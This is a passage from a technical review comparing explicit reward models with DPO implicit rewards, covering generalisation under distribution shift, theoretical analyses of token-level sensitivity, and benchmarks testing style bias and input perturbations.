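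The accuracy gap between explicit and implicit rewards does not follow model size in any simple way. It averages 3.7 points for Gemma 2B, 1.4 for Gemma 7B and 3.2 for Mistral 7B. Some individual gaps are also smaller than the variation between runs. For Gemma 7B trained on Chatbot Arena, the explicit model leads by 1 point, but its accuracy varied by about 3 points between runs. For Mistral 7B trained on Anthropic's data, the lead of 4.9 points is larger than the variation, which was 1.5 points for the implicit reward and 0.1 for the explicit one.

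Lin and colleagues trained the explicit and DPO models on the same data and from the same starting models, but some settings differed. The explicit models trained for one pass and the DPO models for two. The extra pass probably matters little on familiar data, since Gemma 7B reached 80.0% with one pass of DPO and 80.5% with the settings they adopted. They chose the number of passes, the learning rate and β by accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and reused those choices throughout. They did not report results for other settings on the shifted sets, so a different β might have narrowed the gap there.

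### Changing the prompts or the answers

Pairs from another dataset differ from the training pairs in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues ran two further tests with Gemma 2B that each changed mainly one thing.

To measure the effect of a shift in prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The same group of people had labelled all the summaries, so a change in the annotators' taste cannot explain a drop in accuracy. The test does not perfectly isolate the shift in prompts, because summaries of news articles also read differently from summaries of personal stories.

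The test for a shift in answers used UltraFeedback's prompts with new answers from two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had been through further rounds of DPO. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs under the same instructions as the originals. A similar shift occurs in practice when a reward model scores answers from a newer language model than the ones that produced its training data.

The explicit model was more accurate than the implicit reward in both tests, one with unfamiliar prompts and one with unfamiliar answers. This result may not hold for models of other sizes.

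### Where implicit rewards do as well or better

Lin and colleagues also scored their Gemma 2B models on the four main sections of RewardBench, and one of the results went against the general pattern:

| Training data | Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | implicit | 95.8 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 73.6 | 60.1 |
| | explicit | 89.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 62.0 | 56.3 |
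| Anthropic | implicit | 65.6 | 47.7 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| | explicit | 89.3 | 40.4 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
| UltraFeedback | implicit | 93.8 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 63.8 |
| | explicit | 95.8 | 46.6 | 52.4 | 83.0 | 69.4 |

After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward was almost 4 points ahead of the explicit model on average and more than 11 ahead on Reasoning. Lin and colleagues guess that RewardBench's chat pairs resemble the Arena data, which would explain the Chat score but not the lead in Reasoning. With the other two training sets, the explicit model scored 6 to 7 points higher. The choice of data again had a large effect, moving the implicit reward's Safety score from 33% to 68%.

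The evidence for implicit rewards is stronger in mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs and on a separate set of mathematics problems, the implicit rewards did at least as well as the explicit ones. The same was true when they trained on mathematics and tested on code and general chat. They conclude that implicit rewards generalise better to a new subject than to new wording, because they depend more than explicit rewards on the exact tokens of an answer.

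These findings partly conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, whose explicit Gemma 2B, also trained on UltraFeedback, beat the implicit one on Reasoning by 11 points. The two teams used different language models and training settings, and one model's results on one section are weak evidence either way. Their results agree better on familiar data from UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues found the explicit models consistently more accurate there, while Lin and colleagues found that the explicit model led by more than 2 points for both Gemma models and tied for Mistral. The even score of 52% is therefore partly due to the other two training sets.

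In the Hamiltonian cycle experiment, implicit rewards ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%, so the log-ratio form does not prevent a model from learning a precise rule.

### Other languages and images

Almost all of these results are for English. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench's four main sections into 23 languages with Google Translate. They had people check the translations, and removed prompts that were badly translated or only made sense in English. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with 94 to 98% of the labels in a sample, so most labels were still correct after translation.

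Language models judging in words scored 3% lower on average in other languages than in English. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards seem equally affected by the change of language on this test, since both lost more than 8% on average and more than 13% in the worst cases.

Tülu 2 DPO 13B ranked tenth among the models tested, with an average accuracy of 68.1%. Its accuracy varied widely by language, from 57.5% in Persian to 73.6% in German. The standard deviation across languages was 5.0 points, compared with 3.4 and 4.0 for the two explicit reward models in the top ten and 0.8 for GPT-4 Turbo.

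| Change from English, in points | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B (implicit) | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B (explicit) | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B (explicit) | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (judging in words) | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |

Tülu's Reasoning score probably held up because half of it comes from code, which changes little when the text around it is translated. Better translations raised the scores of all kinds of model by 1 to 3 points, and the differences were largest among implicit rewards.

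M-RewardBench also has pairs of translations between English and either German or Chinese, ranked by human translators. Tülu 2 DPO 13B did not reach the top ten on these pairs. Tülu 2.5 13B RM, a later explicit reward model from the same family, reached the top ten with a score of 75.8%.

Malik and colleagues list four benchmarks for reward models that handle images, including Multimodal RewardBench and VL-RewardBench, but implicit rewards do not seem to have published scores on any of them. The implicit reward calculation would also work for a model that reads an image and writes text, because the image would be part of the prompt.

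### Whether DPO models were meant to be scorers

DPO models may be at a disadvantage in this comparison because their developers did not build them to rank answers. Lambert and colleagues note that people use them largely to generate text. A developer who releases a chat model will have picked the version that writes best, and may have trained it past the point where its implicit reward was most accurate. Explicit reward models are built only to score answers, so their developers can tune everything for that purpose.

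This is a fair objection to the 2024 leaderboard, which compared chat models with purpose-built scorers. It is weaker against the matched experiments, because Lin and colleagues selected their DPO settings for ranking accuracy, as they would for a scorer, and a gap of about 3 points remained under distribution shift. Their tuning runs also suggest how much overtraining might reduce accuracy. A third pass through the data lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B's implicit reward by about 1 point in three of four settings.

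The DPO loss also weakens the objection, because it fits the implicit reward to preference pairs just as the ordinary loss fits an explicit one. DPO therefore trains the model to rank those pairs, even if the developer wants it for something else. It is reasonable to expect the ranking to hold on similar pairs, and it did in the matched experiments.

### Implicit rewards since 2024

DPO models have largely disappeared from the top of published comparisons. The 25 leading models listed in RewardBench 2, from 2025, are all either explicit reward models or language models that judge in words. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO-RM-RB2, which scores 68.7%, is an explicit reward model with "DPO" in its name because Malik and colleagues trained it from a DPO model. Starting from the version before DPO gave almost the same result, 68.2%. ArmoRM, the leader of 2024, scores 66.5% on the new benchmark and ranks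 23rd.

Convenience may be part of the reason, since an implicit reward needs a second network and the right reference. But a developer who has already run DPO can use the implicit reward without further training.

Some researchers still include an implicit reward for comparison. In the May 2026 results of *RMGAP*, the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B DPO scored 55.4%, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 70.0%. These models differ in base and training data, so this gap is no better controlled than the one in 2024. The matched experiments stop at 8 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the 3-point deficit persists in much larger models.

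Implicit rewards are also used to score parts of an answer. An answer's implicit reward is a sum with one term per token, so each term can serve as a reward for its token. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how researchers use this to train models on reasoning problems. They label only whether a complete solution is correct, fit an implicit reward to those labels, and use it to score every step. This avoids the expense of having people or models mark each step. Razin and colleagues point out that an explicit model can also score partial answers if its output layer is applied after each step. Reward accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of such step scores, because errors in individual terms can cancel out in the sum.

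## Why implicit rewards depend on the exact wording of answers

Explicit reward models outperform implicit rewards on many tests, even when both start from the same model, train on the same pairs with the same loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward. Both can fit the training pairs almost perfectly, so the gap must come from how they score answers outside the training data.

Razin and colleagues trace the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to their dependence on individual tokens: training on one answer can leave the implicit reward of a reworded version unchanged, or even lower it. Researchers first suspected that implicit rewards do worse because the same model also has to learn to write good answers, but Razin and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

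### Learning to judge and learning to write

An explicit reward model only has to recognise good answers, which is often easier than producing them. DPO seems to face the harder task, because it trains a model to write answers and the implicit reward is a by-product. Lin and colleagues attribute a similar conjecture to Dong and colleagues (2024). *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that when preference data are scarce, a model can learn to assess answers more easily than to produce them.

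Singhal and colleagues found only partial support for this hypothesis in their experiments. When they used a scoring model to label new answers during policy training, an explicit reward model and a separate DPO model did about equally well. In a small follow-up, both kinds of scorer started with the same accuracy on held-out pairs and then trained on a few newer pairs. One task rewarded text to which a large language model assigns a higher probability than a small one does. Five new pairs raised the explicit model's accuracy on this task from 43% to 57%, while the DPO model stayed at 44% even after 50 pairs. The researchers call these results inconclusive.

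Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) developed the argument furthest in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They asked why reinforcement learning with a reward model usually produces better policies than DPO, when in theory it shouldn't. They proved that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. The reward model also contains no information about people's preferences beyond what is in the pairs.

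They found a clear difference in practice when they trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model and the same pairs for DPO and for an explicit reward model. They then used the reward model to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and ran another round of DPO on the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries, even when the policy had already been through DPO on the original pairs.

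Swamy and colleagues argue that the rule behind people's preferences may be much simpler than the behaviour needed to satisfy it. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. An explicit reward model can therefore learn the simple rule quickly, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to follow it. DPO has to learn the complicated behaviour directly from the preference pairs. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy.

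Swamy and colleagues also applied the argument to ranking accuracy. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, explicit reward models were the most accurate. Models that used the sum of the policy's log-probabilities as the reward came next, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, came last. They suggest that the two token-based rewards are less accurate because the models have to learn something more complex.

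### Recognising a correct answer without being able to write it

Razin and colleagues object to this argument because an implicit reward measures a change in probability. A correct answer can become many times more probable and still be far too rare for the model to write.

One example is the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point of a network once. Ten points can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If the network contains a single Hamiltonian cycle, 20 of these orderings describe it, because the route can start at any point and run in either direction. A reference model that guesses at random writes a correct ordering about once in 181,000 attempts. Suppose training makes each correct ordering about 20 times more probable relative to every incorrect one. The log ratios of correct and incorrect orderings then differ by about 3, so the implicit reward ranks every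 pair correctly. But the trained model still writes a correct ordering only about once in 9,000 attempts.

Theorem 1 in their paper generalises this example. Call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can be such a verifier even though

(probability that the policy writes a correct answer) ≤ e^(δ/β) × (probability that the reference model does)

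The factor e^(δ/β) does not grow as problems get harder. If the reference model's chance of success shrinks rapidly as problems get larger, the policy's chance can shrink just as rapidly while its implicit reward remains perfectly accurate.

The factor can be very large, though. With β = 0.01, the value used in their experiments, a margin of 0.03 allows a factor of 20, but a margin of 1 allows a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to be a limit in practice. The theorem is still relevant to accuracy, because any margin above zero is enough to rank a pair correctly.

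Razin and colleagues tested the idea by training Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks of ten points. Each chosen answer was a Hamiltonian cycle, and each rejected answer was an ordering that did not form one. Checking an ordering only requires looking up each step in the list of connections, but no known method finds such cycles quickly in every large network. The implicit reward reached 99.3% accuracy on new networks, but when the researchers had the policies write an answer for each of the 1,200 training and test networks, none was correct.

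The test shows that a model can learn to verify from a modest number of examples without learning to generate. The theorem proves only that a suitable policy exists, so it doesn't address Swamy and colleagues' argument, which concerns how many examples a model needs to find that policy. On this task, the implicit reward needed no more examples than the explicit one. But errors in a proposed Hamiltonian cycle are unusually easy to locate. An ordering fails as soon as it uses a missing connection, so a model can lower the probability of that step. It is harder to locate what makes one summary worse than another.

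Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating answers could help explain why reinforcement learning produces better policies than DPO. They dispute only that it explains the difference in reward accuracy.

### How one training step changes the score of another answer

To find a different cause, Razin and colleagues calculated how a single update on one preference pair changes the reward of an answer outside the training data. They simplified the problem by holding the model's internal representations fixed and letting only its last layer change.

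An explicit reward model represents a prompt and answer as a list of numbers, h(x,y), and computes the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. An update on a pair shifts the weights towards the representation of the chosen answer and away from that of the rejected one. The reward of an unseen answer y′ to a prompt x′ then changes by

η g ⟨h(x′,y′), h(x,y⁺) − h(x,y⁻)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and g = σ(r(x,y⁻) − r(x,y⁺)) is a weight that is largest for pairs the model ranks wrongly. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. The unseen answer's reward increases if its representation is more similar to that of the chosen answer than to that of the rejected one. Its individual tokens don't appear in the formula. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations, so training on "yes" can also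 raise the reward of "certainly".

An implicit reward uses the last layer differently. For every token in the vocabulary, the language model computes a raw score from its internal representation and a set of weights that belongs to that token alone. It then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose the possible answers to a prompt are single words, and training prefers "yes" to "no". This raises the raw score of "yes" and lowers that of "no". If each moves by 0.5, the probabilities change as follows:

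| Answer | Role in training | Probability before | Probability after | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | chosen | 40% | 57.8% | +0.37 |
| no | rejected | 30% | 15.9% | −0.63 |
| certainly | unseen | 20% | 17.5% | −0.13 |
| nope | unseen | 10% | 8.8% | −0.13 |

The raw scores of "certainly" and "nope" haven't changed. Both words lose probability, in the same proportion, only because probabilities must sum to one. Their implicit rewards are therefore equal, even though "certainly" means the same as the chosen answer and "nope" means the same as the rejected one.

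For longer answers, every token of the unseen answer interacts with every token of the two training answers. If all three have 100 tokens, that makes 20,000 interactions. To a close approximation, the implicit reward of y′ changes by

η g β² [ Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl(y⁺) ⟨h(x′,y′_<k), h(x,y⁺_<l)⟩ − Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl(y⁻) ⟨h(x′,y′_<k), h(x,y⁻_<l)⟩ ]

where y′_<k is the part of the unseen answer before its k-th token. The inner products measure how similar the two contexts are, as in the formula for explicit models. The coefficient ρ_kl, which lies between −2 and 2, depends on the tokens that follow those contexts. It is the sum of four terms:

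- 1 if the two tokens are the same, and 0 otherwise
- minus the probability of the unseen answer's token in the training answer's context
- minus the probability of the training answer's token in the unseen answer's context
- plus the overlap between the two next-token distributions, found by multiplying each token's two probabilities and adding up the products

When the tokens are the same, the coefficient is positive, so resembling the chosen answer raises the unseen answer's reward. When they differ, the coefficient can be negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms. With the starting probabilities in the table, the coefficient is 0.5 between the chosen "yes" and an unseen "yes", but −0.3 between "yes" and "certainly". Similar contexts then lower the unseen answer's reward, because "certainly" and "yes" compete for probability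 in the same position. An update can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one, or raise the reward of one that means the same as the rejected one.

In real training the internal representations change too, which adds terms to both formulas that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters in their experiments, so their results also test whether the simplified analysis predicts what happens in full training.

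### A case where the implicit reward can only guess

Their Theorem 2 generalizes the one-word example. It assumes that the internal representations stay fixed, that every answer in the training and test sets is a single token, and that both kinds of reward model can rank all the training pairs correctly. With a small enough learning rate, both learn to do so. The implicit reward still has an accuracy of exactly 50% on pairs of answers that never occurred in training, however long training continues and however good the representations are. This is because the rewards of any two unseen tokens stay equal, and each tie counts as half a win.

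The explicit model can do better, but only if the representations allow it. Training moves its weights towards those that separate the chosen training answers from the rejected ones by the widest possible margin. Eventually it correctly ranks every new pair that those weights rank correctly. This includes the pair in the example if the language model represents "certainly" like "yes" and "nope" like "no". The theorem gives no guarantee for the explicit model if the representations do not reflect what the labels are about.

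The theorem covers new answers but not new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the possible answers stay the same. Ordinary benchmark answers fall between these cases because they are new as whole texts but share most of their words with the training data. This overlap is one reason implicit rewards usually do better than chance.

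### Agreement and disagreement in new words

Razin and colleagues kept their first experiment with real answers simple. In each prompt, they asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four small language models on 80 prompts and tested them on those and 40 new ones.

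With the original answers, both kinds of reward model ranked every pair correctly, including those for new prompts. With reworded answers that had the same meanings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit rewards ranked 2.2% of pairs correctly for the training prompts and 1.9% for the new ones. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

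An accuracy of 2% is far below the 50% in Theorem 2, so the implicit rewards must have been systematically higher for the reworded disagreements. The choice of words may be partly responsible. Two of the four rejected training answers begin with "My", and none of the chosen ones do. Both reworded agreements also begin with "My", while the reworded disagreements begin with "I". A model that had learned to make "My" less probable as a first word would therefore give lower rewards to the agreements, which are the correct answers in this test. Other paraphrases might have given a result closer to 50%. Even so, a scorer that had learned the difference between agreeing and disagreeing would not have failed in this way, and the explicit models had the same misleading cue.

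### Chat and mathematics

Razin and colleagues then trained reward models on realistic data, starting from six language models. One training set had 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback, and the other had 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. For the rewording test, GPT-4.1 rewrote the UltraFeedback test answers with as few of the original words as possible and translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers read 40 of the 400 paraphrases and found that 39 kept the original meaning. GPT-5 mini checked all 400 and flagged 9 as possibly faulty.

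The table gives the average accuracy in percent over the six language models and three training runs of each:

| Test pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Trained on UltraFeedback: implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit | Trained on RewardMATH: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
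| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, explicit reward models scored 75.2% on ordinary held-back pairs, against 64.6% for implicit rewards. On the reworded and translated pairs, the averages were 66.5% and 60.2%. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes in wording. They attribute the gap on ordinary held-back pairs to the same weakness, since those answers also express familiar kinds of content in new words.

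The chat results are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. Rewording lowered the accuracy of explicit models by 6.5 points and that of implicit rewards by 6.7, so the gap between them hardly changed. Translation lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points for explicit models but only about 3 for implicit rewards, even though translation replaces most of the tokens. Perhaps the implicit rewards relied partly on features that survive translation, such as length, layout, names and numbers. Their accuracy also had less room to fall because it was already closer to 50%. Each test set has only 200 pairs, so differences of 2 or 3 points are uncertain.

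After training on RewardMATH, both kinds of model ranked about 97% of held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which cover the same subject in differently written solutions, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%. Guessing would score 50%, so what the implicit rewards had learned from RewardMATH barely helped on the new solutions. The explicit models scored slightly higher on RewardBench than on RewardMATH, so they may have benefited from some feature that correct solutions share in both sets. If so, only the explicit models detected it despite the change in wording.

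### Where attention to exact tokens helps

After training on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards were more accurate than explicit reward models in new domains, averaging 72.0% against 62.1% on mathematics and code. The whole lead came from the RewardBench pairs. On RewardMATH the two were nearly equal, at 59.3% and 59.4%.

The implicit rewards scored 14 points higher on one set of mathematics pairs than on the other, which makes it doubtful that they were better at judging mathematics. RewardBench's correct and incorrect solutions also differ in style, and a scorer sensitive to individual tokens may happen to favour the style of the correct ones.

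The lead of implicit rewards on code is more convincing because it appeared after both kinds of training. Many of the code pairs differ by only one or two tokens, which change the implicit reward directly. An explicit model has to detect the same small change in its representation of the whole program. The explicit model's reward margins were less than half as large on the code pairs as on any other test set.

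Implicit rewards had no advantage when models were trained on mathematics and tested on chat. Both implicit and explicit models scored below 50% on all four versions of the chat pairs, and the explicit models did slightly better. The advantage of implicit rewards in new domains therefore seems specific to RewardBench's mathematics and code.

### Other possible causes

An implicit reward differs from an explicit one in two further ways that might matter. It depends on the model's internal representations at every position in the answer, and those from the middle may mislead because the rest of the text is missing. It also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Razin and colleagues tested both possibilities with Llama 3.1 8B by training an explicit model on the average of the representations at all positions, and an implicit one without a reference model. Both variants behaved much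 like the originals, so neither difference explains the gap. Swamy and colleagues found that subtracting the reference model's log-probability did reduce accuracy on their summaries, but the policy's log-probabilities alone were already less accurate than an explicit model.

A third kind of reward model gives the language model a prompt, an answer and a question about whether the answer is correct, then uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward. This reward is also a token probability, but the token is always the same, whatever words the answer contains. In the experiment on agreement and disagreement, it ranked every reworded pair correctly. After training on RewardMATH, it scored 91.8% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the implicit rewards scored 51.5%. The problem therefore comes from using the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, not from computing a reward from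 probabilities in general.

Razin and colleagues also compared the size of the reward margins, after dividing them by the standard deviation of each model's rewards so that differences in scale would not matter:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | same dataset | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| | reworded or translated | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| | mathematics and code | 0.81 | 0.73 |
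| RewardMATH | same dataset | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| | chat and code | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Explicit reward models had larger margins than implicit ones in every category, which can make reinforcement learning easier. However, the margins do not measure whether a model ranked the pair correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models had a large average margin (1.09) on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, but their accuracy was only 51.3%, little better than guessing.

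### Why Lin and colleagues found no gap on familiar data

On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, explicit reward models beat implicit ones by an average of 10.6 points in Razin and colleagues' experiments, but their lead never reached 3 points in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

The amount of training data may account for much of this. Lin and colleagues used 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, while Razin and colleagues used a sample of 2,000. If a model has to learn the implicit reward separately for different ways of saying the same thing, it needs many examples to cover them. Most phrases in a held-back answer will have occurred somewhere in the larger set, but many will be missing from the smaller one. A model that goes through the 2,000 pairs five times can also fit their labels by memorising particular words, and the models in the smaller experiment did reach more than 99% accuracy on their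 training pairs.

Differences in settings are a less likely reason. Both teams trained their implicit rewards with the same learning rate, and their values of β were 0.03 and 0.01. Razin and colleagues tried higher and lower values of both settings with one of their language models, and the pattern remained.

Other results fit the explanation less well. Singhal and colleagues began with only 1,600 pairs and found similar accuracies for the two methods, though their tasks were mostly narrow and artificial, such as using as many words as possible from a fixed list. An experiment that changed only the number of training pairs would show whether the explanation is right.

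The two papers agree better about unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues' other test sets differed from the training data in both wording and subject, and explicit models nearly always did better than implicit rewards on them. This is expected, because implicit rewards are more sensitive to wording. None of those sets consisted of pairs of near-identical programs, on which implicit rewards do best.

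### Training the log ratio on partial answers

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) presents evidence that much of the problem with implicit rewards lies in how developers train the log ratio. Ordinary training constrains only the ratio's sum over the complete answer. Many different sets of token scores produce the same sum, including some that give high scores to formatting or other features that tend to accompany correct answers. Any failure caused by the ratio itself could be fixed only by using a different kind of reward model.

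The paper's method keeps the log ratio but trains it at every point in the answer. After each token, it takes the average log ratio per token so far:

(β/t) × Σ_(i≤t) log[ π(y_i | x, y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Training pushes this average above a fixed threshold if the complete solution is correct, and below the negative of that threshold if it is not. Every partial solution gets the same label as the complete one. A misleading score early in the answer now affects the loss even if a later score offsets it.

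The researchers trained reward models on mathematical solutions written in a structured format, with labels such as "ASSESS" and "VERIFY" on the steps. They then tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in solutions that have a different format. The scores are averages of F1, a measure of how well a model finds the faulty steps, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Starting model | Implicit reward from DPO | Log ratio trained at every token | Explicit reward model (Q-RM) |
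|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.3 |

When the format changed and the task was to judge individual steps, the new method beat DPO's implicit reward by 3 to 11 points and was slightly ahead of the explicit model in three of the four cases. When the models only had to choose the best of several complete solutions in the familiar format, the gain over DPO was just 0.1 to 1.8 points.

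Some of the improvement may come from other parts of the method, which also averages over tokens, adds a threshold and learns from separate correct and incorrect solutions instead of preference pairs. Another implicit reward, tested separately, learned from the same kind of correctness labels but only at the end of each solution. It scored about as low as DPO's on ProcessBench, so the change of labels alone does not explain the gain. ProcessBench measures how well a model finds errors in mathematics, and it remains open whether training on partial answers would also make an implicit reward more reliable on reworded chat answers.

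## What else moves the ranking: style, user preferences and inherited values

Other things besides exact wording can mislead a reward. A model may rank a wrong answer first because it is longer or more neatly formatted. It may also overlook the kind of answer a particular user asked for, or favour values that its base model picked up in pretraining. Researchers have tested each of these influences, but only some of the tests include DPO models.

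### The same answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from content by presenting every answer in three versions: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote almost all the answers, right and wrong, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful replies.

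In mathematics and code, the team sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. In chat, they had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct answer, and people verified both versions. For example, one correct answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong version replaces superposition with quantum entanglement. An explicit reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave the two almost equal rewards, 4.48 and 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a version of the wrong answer with an extra clause at the end.

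Three versions of each answer make nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Chosen: detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Chosen: Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

A scorer that always picked the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would get 100% on the easy comparisons, 0% on the hard ones and 50% overall.

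Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models. These are the accuracies of five of them, in percent:

| Model | Reward | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | explicit | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | explicit | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | implicit | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | implicit | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 63.8 |
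| RM-Mistral-7B | explicit | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 63.5 |

Skywork's model had the best average of all the models tested, but it did worse than random guessing when style favoured the wrong answer. On these hard comparisons, its accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Of the 20 best models, 13 scored below 50% on the hard comparisons.

Of the two DPO models, Tülu favours elaborate answers about as strongly as RM-Mistral-7B does, while SOLAR slightly favours plain ones. These three models scored within a point of one another when the two answers matched in style, so the large differences in the other columns come from style. SOLAR's preference for plain answers also fits its success on RewardBench's trick pairs, where the wrong answer often looks more polished.

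Researchers still use the nine-way grid to test new reward models, among them *AdaJudge* (2026).

### A result in favour of DPO

Liu and colleagues also compared DPO models with explicit reward models trained on the same preference data. All of them came from the Tülu 2.5 series, and the reference model was Tülu 2 13B. The table gives average accuracy on RM-Bench, in percent:

| Training data | Implicit reward | Explicit reward | Policy's probability alone |
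|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward scored higher every time, by 2 to 5 points. Liu and colleagues credit the reference model, because leaving it out lowered the score by 6 to 14 points. This shows that an implicit reward needs its reference model, but it doesn't explain why the implicit reward beat an explicit reward model, which has no reference model. Part of the drop occurs because a policy's own probability favours short answers. That preference gets hard comparisons right and easy ones wrong, which pulls the average towards 50%, but it cannot explain the two scores below 50%.

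The result conflicts with the experiments of Lin and colleagues, in which explicit models were about 3 points more accurate on unfamiliar data. The design of RM-Bench may account for some of the difference. The two answers differ in style in six of every nine comparisons, so a scorer that is less sensitive to style gains a lot. If an explicit model has learned to score elaborate answers higher, the ability to generalise that helps it with new wording would also carry this bias over to new texts and lower its accuracy here. Separate results for easy and hard comparisons would test this explanation, but Liu and colleagues report only averages for these models.

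Sampling error may explain the smallest of the four leads. The average weights the four domains equally, so each of the 129 chat prompts counts about four times as much as each of the 529 mathematics prompts. Sampling error is less likely to explain the 5-point lead.

### Altered inputs with the same correct order

Another way to look for irrelevant influences is to change a pair without changing which answer is better. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 such changes to RewardBench. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases and typing errors, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety. The table shows the accuracy of two explicit reward models before and after seven of the changes, in percent:

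| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 |
| Typing errors with neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 |
| Format of final answers swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 |
| "# bad" in the working program, "# good" in the buggy one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 |
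| Each program followed by the other, which never runs | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 |

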